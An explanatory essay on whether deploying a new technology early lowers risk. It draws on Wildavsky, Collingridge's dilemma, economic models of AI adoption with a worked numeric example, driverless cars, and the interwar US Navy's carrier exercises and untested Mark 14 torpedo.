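# Whether early deployment of a new technology reduces risk by exposing its failures while stakes are low

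## The argument and the five conditions it needs

Early deployment means putting a technology to real use before it is mature and before much depends on it. A city might let an unproven program sort complaints about parking, or an air force might fly a new type of aircraft on peacetime patrols. Some people argue that governments and armed forces should do this deliberately as a safety measure, because every new technology has faults and it is better to find them while they can do little harm. People have made this argument for decades in disputes over chemicals and nuclear power, and it has recently returned in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives it as a reason for releasing models in stages. Critics answer that early users tend to entrench a poor design and come to depend on it, and that they learn nothing from its failures if nobody monitors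 it.

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A new technology has faults that its designers did not foresee.
2. Some of those faults come to light only when ordinary people use the technology for real work.
3. The stakes, meaning the harm that one failure can do, rise as more people use the technology and use it for weightier things.
4. So a fault that comes to light early does less harm than the same fault would do later.
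5. People who find a fault early can correct it, or give the technology up, before more depends on it.
6. The technology will probably come into wide use sooner or later anyway.
7. Using it early and on a small scale therefore lowers the total harm.

Suppose someone buys a new oven in November and has twenty guests coming at Christmas. If she roasts a chicken in it on a few weeknights, she learns that the back corner burns and spoils only one supper. Otherwise she finds out on Christmas Day, while cooking for all her guests. People tend to overlook the argument's assumption that wide use is coming anyway. If no guests were coming, she would have much less reason to risk a spoiled supper to test the oven.

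### Wildavsky on trial and error

The best-known defence of this view comes from Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that first models are rarely reliable and that their bugs go away with experience. The fewer the trials, he argued, the fewer mistakes there are to learn from and "the more error remains uncorrected". He admitted that pioneers are worse off for this.

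Nine years later Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), turned the letter's theme into a general theory. He contrasted anticipation, predicting dangers and preventing them in advance, with resilience, recovering from harm and learning from it, and he usually preferred resilience. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay, Short (1990) quotes the line from Wildavsky that is closest to the case for early deployment: "one must sample the unknown in small doses". But Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and by Short's account he favoured anticipation where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it.

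Wildavsky's argument is harder to apply to governments because the trial and error he describes is decentralised. In Walter Olson's summary, in Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, very large numbers of people make small forays into the unknown, and some of them come to harm. A ministry that installs one system in every office is making a single large foray. Wildavsky recognised this difference in the 1979 letter, where he wrote that resilience in energy supply depends on variety and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

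Short also objected that the people who suffer from the errors are often not the people who gain from the trials, that firms and governments hide bad news, and that some damage, such as damage to the biosphere, may pass a threshold beyond which there is no recovery. He also thought Wildavsky gave practical use too much credit for revealing hazards, since scientists had discovered many of them through research and careful monitoring.

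This last objection depends on where knowledge of harm comes from. Learning by doing means getting information about harms that comes only from using a technology, and wider use provides more of it. (Economists also use the phrase for costs that fall with practice.) Learning by waiting means getting information about harms from time, research or laboratory tests, without anyone using the technology. If most of what people need to know will come from waiting, the case for early deployment is weak.

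### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, restates this as a tension between knowledge and control, and gives a political reason for the loss of control: groups develop an interest in keeping the technology. Other technologies also come to depend on it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare a technology in this state to a train on a track.

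Economists have two terms for what Collingridge called entrenchment. Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the order of early choices as well as the merits of the options. Lock-in, which W. Brian Arthur modelled in 1989, means that switching away from an adopted technology has become too costly, even when the alternative is better.

Supporters and opponents of early deployment can both cite Collingridge's dilemma without misreading it. Supporters argue that because people learn about harms through use, and control is easiest at the start, use should begin early. Opponents argue that use itself creates dependence, so each early adopter is one more person with a reason to resist a later change. They disagree about whether, as use spreads, people will learn about the harms before it becomes too hard to change course. The dilemma alone does not answer this question, and Liebert and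 Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

The record is mixed. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators have mostly caught up when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators reduced their emissions. Control has been slower and more contentious when scientists had to discover a new mechanism of harm after the product was in wide use, as with the refrigerant and aerosol gases that deplete the ozone layer.

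Collingridge thought decision-makers could keep technology under control if they kept several options open, preferred technologies with low fixed costs, and avoided decisions that they could not take in increments. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks. An advocate of early deployment who took this advice would be quick to try small, cheap, replaceable technologies and much slower to deploy anything like a power station.

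The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, now gives governments similar advice. Its *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* recommends controlled, repeated experiments, so that failures, which it treats as inevitable, "occur quickly and generate lessons learned". It suggests starting in low-risk areas. The Finnish government's shared centre for finance and personnel first used simple software to automate clerical steps, which prepared the way for machine learning. The OECD applies the same reasoning to a more modest aim than preventing a disaster, since it wants to limit cost and risk while officials get used to the technology.

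### The five conditions

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other hazards, gives two necessary conditions for trial and error to work: the effects of errors must be bearably mild, and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly promptly. Early deployment needs both. It also needs early failures to be a guide to later ones, and somebody able and willing to act on them. The five conditions are therefore resemblance, low stakes, detection, correction and reversibility.

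One small episode from Morone and Woodhouse's history of pesticides meets all five conditions. American growers began spraying inorganic poisons in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. The orchardists had good reason to care because they needed bees to pollinate their crops. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and the orchardists quickly complied, at almost no cost to themselves.

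Resemblance means that early failures are of the same kind as those that would matter later. The same sprays failed this condition. Dead bees showed up quickly, but arsenic was also building up in the ground, and by the 1920s some orchard soils held up to 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural amount. Newly planted trees struggled to survive there, and nothing growers learned from the bees would have warned them of this. Without resemblance, people fix a series of small faults, grow confident, and then meet a large failure of a kind they have never seen. Civil aviation meets the condition better, because airlines track minor failures closely and these provide some evidence about what causes crashes. Technologies whose harm comes from mass behaviour meet it less well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of smartphones and social media, whose effects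 on driving and on adolescents probably could not, for the most part, have been revealed by a trial with a few hundred users.

Stakes are low when a single failure does little harm, which having few users does not guarantee. In 1975 a single chemical plant in Hopewell, Virginia, turned out to have given its workers brain and liver disorders with the pesticide kepone, and to have polluted the James River so badly that the authorities closed it to commercial fishing for several years. When this condition is missing, the first failure is already the disaster that early deployment was supposed to prevent. Permanent damage also makes the stakes high, even when few people are affected, as when a poisoned aquifer that supplies one village takes centuries to recover.

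The next condition is detection, which means that someone has to notice the failure and trace it to the technology. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. People can also see the harm and blame the wrong thing. In 1925, newspapers wrongly attributed an outbreak of illness in New Jersey and Philadelphia to spray residues on fruit. Without detection, a failure can be mistaken for a success. The advice to start small faces this problem now. The OECD found few updated reports on how government AI pilots had turned out, and it quotes a 2025 finding by a British parliamentary committee that the government had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". Officials may be failing quickly and cheaply, as the OECD recommends, without other departments hearing about it.

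Correction requires someone with both the power and the motive to fix the fault. The motive was weak in the case of arsenic on American fruit. Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears with excess arsenic in 1919, and the federal Bureau of Chemistry spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. Then a British family fell ill from imported American apples, the British press took up the story, and the British government threatened to embargo all American produce. The shippers promptly limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit sold to Americans improved more gradually, and its residues stayed above the British limit because the farm lobby was strong in Congress. Everyone involved knew about the fault by then, but American customers could not penalize the shippers for it as British customers could.

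The fifth condition, reversibility, means that people can scale back the use or change the design once they know of the harm. It can fail even where everybody wants a remedy, because the remedy costs too much. Collingridge described how this happens in energy planning. Planners build power stations ahead of expected demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, the demand appears, and building less begins to look reckless. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost", which is useful to estimate before a deployment begins. A department that cannot say how it would do its work if it switched the new system off next month has probably lost reversibility already.

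These conditions can conflict with one another. The surest way to keep stakes low is to use the technology for trivial tasks, but the faults that appear there may differ greatly from those in serious tasks. Detecting rare faults takes heavy use, which makes it harder to reverse the deployment. An advocate of early deployment therefore has to specify how much use, on what tasks, and for how long.

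Decision-makers also have some control over whether the conditions hold. Morone and Woodhouse advise them to create any that are missing, by first putting protections in place and then learning from error. Their best example is 1970s research on recombinant DNA, which involved splicing genes from one organism into another. Regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest. Scientists tested worst-case scenarios in the laboratory, and regulators relaxed the rules in stages as the results came in.

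### Three alternatives

People who claim that early deployment reduces risk often don't say what they are comparing it with. The three main alternatives are rushed adoption, operational testing and not adopting the technology at all. Rushed adoption is late, rapid adoption under the pressure of a crisis. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists it among the dangers of slow AI adoption by the US government. In operational testing, a system's ordinary users try out the complete system in realistic conditions, without putting it into real use.

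Early deployment can be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has one hidden fault, which would do 100 units of harm if it emerged in the middle of a crisis. Early use on a small scale is certain to expose the fault and does 10 units of harm, so it is much better than rushed adoption, which does 100. Now add a testing programme that takes resources worth 2 units and finds 95% of such faults. Its expected loss is 2 plus 5% of 100, or 7, so testing is better than early deployment. If the tests find only half of such faults, the expected loss is 52 and early deployment is better.

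The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a test can reveal, which varies widely between technologies. Gene splicing was easy to test under controlled conditions, but a reactor meltdown is not. Morone and Woodhouse doubt that engineers would learn enough even from causing one on purpose, because a meltdown can take many courses and each test would show only one.

Declining to adopt a new technology carries its own risks, because people go on using whatever they had before. Wildavsky made this argument about nuclear power, whose alternatives included coal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that coal-fired electricity was still causing 13,200 deaths a year from respiratory illness in the United States in 2010. A government that rejects a technology in calm years may also adopt it hastily in a crisis, and supporters of early deployment tend to assume that it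 will. If they are right, refusing now only delays a rushed adoption, but if the government could have done without the technology permanently, the harm from early use was unnecessary.

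## What economic models say about adopting early in order to learn

The calculations above assumed that the hidden fault existed. Usually nobody knows beforehand whether a new technology will be seriously harmful, and a government has to decide how widely to use it while finding out. Since 2023 several economists have modeled this decision. In their models a planner, who stands in for a government that weighs everyone's interests, chooses how much to use the technology, learns something about its harms, and then chooses again. Generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, prompted these models, but most of the mathematics would apply equally well to other technologies, such as a pesticide.

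The models' recommendations conflict, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about whether people learn about a technology's harms by using it or by waiting, and whether people can stop using it afterwards.

### When time alone reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make the case for going slowly. They model an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology and can each switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

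Call the planner's belief that a disaster is coming µ. As long as no disaster has happened, this belief falls over time:

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

Here λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 0.05 a year in their main illustration, which makes the average wait 20 years. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, so a planner who starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that one is coming would lower that to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40.

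The equation has no term for how many sectors use the technology, so the planner learns only by waiting, at the same rate whether all sectors use it or none do. The two economists chose this assumption for simplicity, but they think it is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads.

Sectors differ in how much damage a disaster would do in them. At any moment, the planner lets sectors adopt if their potential damage is below a threshold and makes the rest wait, so sectors adopt in order from safest to most dangerous. The threshold rises as a disaster comes to look less likely. It also rises as the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, because there is then more to gain from switching. It is lower when sectors are more likely to get stuck.

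In the illustration, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The new technology starts level with the old one and improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. The formula for the threshold implies that no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18 years, and that under a third should have adopted by year 30 and more than three quarters by year 40. Acemoglu and Lensman call this path convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

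A planner who waits gives up little in this example, because the new technology is only about 11 percent better than the old one after 18 years.

Faster improvement in a new technology brings the first adoption forward but delays full adoption. If the new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster, the formula gives a first adoption at about year 9, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, waiting a few years sacrifices little by comparison. Faster improvement delays full adoption only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces, and it speeds up adoption where the damage is smaller.

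Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company, for instance, could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. One remedy the paper proposes is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely and make the others wait until a set date.

All of this advice depends on the assumption that the planner learns even if no one uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn about misuse in general or safe use in a particular sector. This might justify experiments in a few sectors, a question they leave to future work.

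### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, modelled the case in which people learn about harms only from real use. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) concludes that this generally favours adopting faster. Economic Policy's summary of the article, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to schools and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market. On this view, a pause makes sense if people will learn about the harms during it.

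In the article's January 2024 manuscript, Gans (2024), the model has two periods. In each, the planner picks an adoption rate x between 0 (no use) and 1 (full use). Full use for one period brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, also does harm d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes the technology is harmful with probability µ and multiplies the value of the second period by a discount factor δ.

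If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner discovers this by the end of the first period is x, the same number as the adoption rate. Full adoption always exposes the harm, and adoption at 10 percent exposes it one time in ten. There are no false alarms. If no harm comes to light, the planner lowers the estimate of danger from µ to

µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ]

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Provided the first period teaches enough to make full use worthwhile after a quiet result, the expected value of choosing x is

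x(b − µd) + δ[(1 − µx)b − µ(1 − x)d]

The part before the plus sign is what the planner expects to gain or lose in the first period. The rest is the value of moving to full use in the second period unless harm has been discovered. Harm is discovered with probability µx, and exists but remains hidden with probability µ(1 − x).

Gans calls a planner optimistic when b is greater than µd, meaning the technology looks worthwhile before anyone has learned anything. An optimistic planner should adopt fully at once, since wide use has a positive expected benefit and also reveals the most. A pessimistic planner expects a net loss in the first period but may still adopt fully, because the information gained is useful later. Partial adoption is never best here, because both the expected loss and the chance of discovery rise in proportion to x.

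This changes when adoption is irreversible, so that the planner can expand use in the second period but cannot reduce it, even after discovering the harm. An optimistic planner is then more cautious than one who expects to learn nothing. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise not adopt at all, may adopt a little in order to learn.

If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, the planner does not need to adopt the technology to learn about it. The planner then adopts early only if early use is worthwhile apart from any learning, and irreversibility is a further reason to wait for the test results.

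### A worked example

In an example with b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and µ = 0.35, a harmless technology is worth 1 per period at full use, and a harmful one loses 2 (the benefit of 1 less the harm of 3). The planner thinks there is a 35 percent chance that the technology is harmful, so the first period of full use has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. A planner who could learn nothing would narrowly decide against using it.

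| Choice in the first period | Can use be scaled back? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | Yes | +0.535 |
| 10 percent pilot | Yes | +0.013 |
| Full adoption | No | −0.095 |
| 46 percent adoption | No | +0.089 |
| Wait for a laboratory test that catches half of harms | Either | +0.27 |
| Never adopt | Either | 0 |

With full reversible adoption, the planner loses 0.05 on average in the first period and then knows for certain whether the technology is harmful. There is a 65 percent chance that it is harmless, in which case the second period is worth 1, or 0.9 after the discount, so this outcome adds 0.585 to the expected value. If the technology is harmful, the planner drops it and the second period is worth zero. The total expected value is 0.535.

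If the same decision is irreversible, the planner still learns the truth but can't act on it. The expected loss of 0.05 repeats in the second period at a discount, and the value falls to −0.095. The technology and its dangers are unchanged, so reversibility alone determines whether full early adoption is a good idea.

If adoption can't be reversed, the planner does best by adopting at about 46 percent. The first period then brings an average loss of 0.023. Expanding to full use after a quiet first period adds 0.245, and the risk of getting stuck with a harmful technology at 46 percent use subtracts 0.133. Some exposure is worth accepting, but the planner has to keep the technology out of a good part of the economy. A slightly more optimistic planner, who put the chance of harm at 30 percent, would adopt at about 59 percent.

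The 10 percent pilot risks very little, but it does surprisingly badly because it would catch a harm only one time in ten. A quiet result lowers the planner's belief that the technology is harmful only from 35 percent to just under 33 percent. Adoption breaks even at a belief of one third, so the planner would go ahead with very little to gain. A pilot below about 7 percent would be safer still, but too small to change any later decision, because the planner would decline to adopt whether or not it found harm.

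The laboratory test does much better than the pilot but worse than full reversible adoption. With these numbers, waiting for the test beats full reversible adoption only if the test catches more than about 92 percent of harms. If adoption is irreversible, waiting for a test that catches just 22 percent is better than the planner's best option for adopting early. The case for early deployment is therefore stronger the easier use is to undo and the worse laboratories are at finding the harm.

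The starting belief matters as well. With the same b, d and δ, full reversible adoption stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm passes about 49 percent. (The formula printed in the 2024 manuscript would put this limit at about 90 percent, but it has a minus sign where the payoffs give a plus.)

### How much a small trial can teach

The pilot performs poorly because of the assumption that a trial with a tenth of the users has a tenth of the chance of exposing the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead assumes that the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first few users and then flattens out. In the extreme case, a trial on a tiny sample is as informative as a full release.

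If the chance of discovery in the worked example rose with the square root of the adoption rate, a 10 percent pilot would catch a harm 32 percent of the time, and its value would rise from 0.013 to about 0.15. The pilot would no longer be nearly useless, though it would still be worth less than full reversible adoption.

The right curve depends on the harm. A fault that affects one user in twenty will almost certainly turn up among a hundred users. One that affects one user in ten thousand has about a 1 percent chance of turning up among a hundred users and a 10 percent chance among a thousand, which is close to the proportional rule. Some harms do not exist at small scale. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first but changes how people behave once it is widely used. Anyone proposing a pilot should say which kind of harm they are looking for, because a few hundred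 users are enough to reveal the common fault but very unlikely to reveal the others.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments with AI and for ways to make its adoption more reversible. This advice is slightly at odds with his model's results when adoption is reversible, where the planner adopts either fully or not at all. It fits much better with the case where adoption is irreversible, and with harms that show up in small groups.

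### Trials with a decision at the end

In the models so far, one planner makes every decision. In reality, a company usually decides when to release a product, and it may honestly believe the product is safer than the government thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues study how a regulator should respond.

Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm. This works well when the company and the regulator agree about the risk, but an optimistic company expects to pay very little and so releases the technology too widely. The regulator could set a higher rate for optimistic companies. However, it cannot observe what a company believes, and companies would have an incentive to feign pessimism to get a lower rate.

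Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits work better. The regulator allows full release immediately if it is confident enough that the benefits exceed the harms, and otherwise caps the number of users for a trial period. The cap is higher when the information is likely to be valuable later and lower when each extra user brings more expected harm now. Everyone sees the results of the trial, and the regulator then either approves the product for general use or makes the company withdraw it. Financial regulators already do something like this in "sandboxes", where firms test products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started the practice in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted it.

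If release cannot be reversed, the regulator's best policy is to allow products that look beneficial and forbid the rest, without a trial. This seems to contradict the worked example, where a planner facing irreversible adoption did best at 46 percent. The results differ because Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight. That removes the chance to withdraw the product, but also the chance to expand it after good news, which is what made partial adoption worthwhile in the example. Their result therefore shouldn't be taken as an argument against limited trials of technologies that are hard to withdraw.

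Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats that case more carefully. In its model, people learn both by doing and by waiting, and the two can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after a technology has been in use long enough. A firm decides how fast to scale up and can never scale back down. It will accept more risk than society would, because it either escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know things the regulator does not.

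One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, then revises the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may go more slowly without penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it likes to take. In their proof, a firm with a taste for risk stays below the limit only if it has seen something worrying or thinks it may soon, and society then has even more reason than the firm to welcome the delay. They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through.

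The speed limit depends on the regulator's own beliefs, so the proof does not give a specific limit, and a badly informed regulator will set a bad one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide the limit and how to monitor and enforce it. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful AI systems seems premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because under the belief equation given earlier, three quiet years would lower a planner's estimate only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. Most of the reassurance would have to come from what people learned by using the systems.

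### Driverless cars

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is an early attempt to quantify the choice between releasing a technology early and waiting. It used a simulation to compare road deaths in the United States under different release rules for driverless cars. One rule allowed the cars on sale once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules held them back until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would keep improving after release, partly because their makers would learn from miles on the road.

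The early rule saved more lives in the short run under nearly all the conditions modeled. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives than the early rule, and under some conditions it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

These assumptions favored early release. A car that is already 10 percent safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day, so society can learn without an initial loss. The planner in the worked example faced a harder case because they expected a loss at first. Kalra and Groves also assumed that someone could establish, before the cars went on sale, that they were 10 percent safer.

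Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has since reported that its cars crash less often than human drivers. This supports the simulation's premise that driverless cars can become safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show whether waiting leads to more deaths, because there is no comparison case in which the cars stayed off the roads until they were nearly perfect.

Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

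### What the models leave out

The models mostly assume detection and correction, two of the five conditions for early deployment. In Gans's model, the planner learns of harm automatically. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, companies can disagree with the regulator, but they disagree honestly, and the trial results are public, so nobody hides a bad result.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the operator of a harmful system conceals the harm half the time. The value of full reversible adoption then drops from 0.535 to 0.22, which is lower than the value of waiting for the laboratory test. If the operator always conceals the harm and the planner takes the silence for good news, the value is −0.095, the same as when adoption is irreversible, because the planner never learns that the system should be switched off. Full reversible adoption still has positive value in this example as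 long as a harm has at least a 15 percent chance of being revealed.

The models also assume a well-meaning planner who stops use wherever possible on learning that the technology is harmful. Real regulators may be captured, coming to serve the industry they oversee. Guerreiro and colleagues call this a significant risk but do not model it. Early deployment may make capture more likely by creating an industry with money to defend. The models also fix reversibility from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of getting stuck with the technology, however long it has been in use, and Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or irreversible. A planner who worried, like Collingridge, that a technology becomes harder to control with use would value an early trial more and a long one less.

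These models also omit the possibility that a crisis will force a rushed adoption, so a planner who waits loses only time. Including that possibility would make waiting look worse, by an amount that depends on how likely the crisis is.

The models are least reliable for harms so large that there is no second period. In the worked example, a planner who discovers harm and stops gets a second period worth zero, which represents life continuing as before. A harm that leaves no second period would take that away too. The calculation also favors adoption more when harm is rarer but proportionally larger. If the harm is ten times as large and one tenth as likely, so that d is 30 and µ is 0.035, the expected harm is unchanged, but the value of full reversible adoption rises from 0.535 to about 0.82 because the technology will very probably turn out to be safe. A planner who cares only about averages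 would therefore adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their way of weighing output against damage may not hold for existential risk, and Gans wrote mainly with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats in mind, which a society can survive and correct.

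## The US Navy between the wars: carriers exercised every year, torpedoes hardly tested

The models above mostly assume that a fault comes to light once enough people use the technology. The US Navy between the world wars offers a rough test of that assumption. It took its aircraft carriers to sea every year for large mock battles and recorded what went wrong. Over the same years it developed a new submarine torpedo but almost never exploded one in a test. When war came in December 1941, the carrier force had more than a decade of practice. The torpedo had three serious faults, which the Navy took 21 months to find and fix.

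### Langley and the Fleet Problems

The Navy commissioned its first carrier, USS Langley, in 1922. Langley was a converted coal ship, useful mainly for experiments. It first joined the Navy's annual exercises, called Fleet Problems, in March 1925 off California (MacDonald, *Flattops in the War Games*). The Navy held 21 Fleet Problems between 1923 and 1940. Most of its major warships took part, split into two opposing fleets, and umpires decided which ships had been sunk.

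Langley's most useful lessons were about managing traffic on its deck. Wires stretched across the deck caught each plane as it landed, but a plane that missed them would hit anything parked ahead, so the crew had to clear the deck between landings. Under Captain Joseph Reeves, the crew began putting up a collapsible wire barrier for each landing and parking planes behind it. In *The Angled Deck*, a British naval aviator credits the Americans with introducing the barrier and says it made flying operations far faster. Reeves and his second-in-command also gave each deckhand one job and a matching shirt colour, according to Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history site. Men in green unhooked the plane, men in blue pushed it forward and men in purple refuelled it.

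Some longer-serving aviators thought this pace was dangerous, but the safety record was excellent. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* traces all later US carrier flight operations to Reeves's changes.

### The mock attack on the Panama Canal

Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, was the first exercise for the two big carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, which the Navy had converted from half-built battle-cruisers. The attacking fleet, Black, had to put the Panama Canal out of action, and Blue had to defend it. Each side had one carrier. Admiral William Pratt, commanding Black, planned to send Saratoga round by the Galápagos Islands with battleships and destroyers for protection. Partly because the exercise budget didn't cover enough fuel for the destroyers, Reeves, by then a rear admiral, suggested that Saratoga make the run with a single cruiser. The two ships became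 the Navy's first independent carrier task force.

At dawn on 26 January, Saratoga launched 70 planes from about 140 miles out and surprised the defenders. The umpires ruled the canal's locks destroyed.

Much else went wrong. Lexington's planes took off to attack battleships that scouts had reported in the wrong place. The battleships were 15 miles away, hidden in a squall, and they came out and opened fire on Lexington. Saratoga's escort ran low on fuel, and several of the attacking planes ran so short that they had to land and "surrender". After the raid, Blue battleships found Saratoga in fog and "sank" it, and a Blue submarine "sank" it again a little later.

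Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, gave half of his report to aviation and complained that the carriers had often been in great danger. Pratt replied in effect that closing the canal was worth losing a carrier. The Navy drew on both views. In Fleet Problem X, held in the Caribbean in 1930, it treated a carrier with its cruisers and destroyers as one high-speed striking unit, according to *Carrier Evolution VI*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Aspects Carrier and Cruiser Design* (1930) argued that carriers working far from the main fleet needed cruisers for gun power, and that Lexington and Saratoga were too valuable to use as scouts for a line of cruisers.

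Wiley's worry still applied ten years later. A carrier has to steam into the wind to launch and land planes, whichever way the rest of the fleet is going. An Army observer, whose report is in the Office of the Chief of the Air Corps' *Fleet Problem XX* (1939), saw carriers end a day's flying about 50 miles from the ship on which the fleet kept station. On the day of the main battle, they sheltered between divisions of battleships and came under simulated stray shellfire. The observer also saw bombers finish many attacks before any anti-aircraft gun engaged them. The Navy was then trying out a new doctrine for spacing its carriers.

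So the Navy fixed some of the faults found in the yearly exercises much faster than others. A captain could change the routine on his own deck, but protecting carriers meant rearranging the whole fleet around them, and many officers still thought of the fleet as a line of battleships.

### What the rules left out

The exercises also taught some doubtful lessons because their rules were artificial. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the umpires should have ruled Lexington sunk in 1929, but called it damaged to keep it in the exercise. They also let Saratoga continue both times it was sunk. When Saratoga's escort ran low on fuel, a Blue cruiser that Saratoga had just "sunk" changed sides to replace the escort but, against the rules, kept reporting Saratoga's position to the Blue commander. These decisions gave the crews more practice, but they also meant the commanders did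 not have to learn how to fight on without a carrier.

Nobody fired live weapons at the ships, so the umpires had to guess what the weapons would do. Time reported that in Fleet Problem XIV, in 1933, they charged both big carriers with losses to battleship guns that were firing one-pound blanks. According to Weapons and Warfare, they also ruled that patrol planes would suffer heavily and do little damage to large warships. These rulings might have been right, but an exercise could not show whether they were, because its result depended on what the umpires already believed.

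Caution also limited what the Navy learned about fighting at night. In September 1923, seven destroyers ran aground while steaming fast in the dark, and the Navy then cut back realistic night training. The Japanese navy kept training at night and accepted the danger. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, connects this to American cruisers' heavy losses in night battles around the Solomon Islands in 1942.

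The worst assumption in the exercises turned out to be that torpedoes would run at the right depth and explode. Umpires relied on it in 1929 when they ruled that a submarine had sunk Saratoga. On 9 April 1943, the submarine USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese carriers at short range and sank none of them.

### A torpedo almost nobody had exploded

The Mark 14 torpedo was the Navy's newest submarine weapon in 1941. Its Mark 6 exploder had a magnetic sensor, meant to set off the warhead underneath a ship, where there was no armour, and a pin to set it off if the torpedo struck the side. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's guns and torpedoes, had developed the torpedo and the exploder at its station in Newport, Rhode Island.

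In May 1926 the station fired two torpedoes with the new magnetic exploder at an old submarine. One blew it in half, and the other passed underneath without exploding, according to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* and the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. The official history, Rowland and Boyd's *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, mentions only the success, but its chapter *Torpedoes* acknowledges that the Navy never ran another destructive test of a magnetic exploder before the war.

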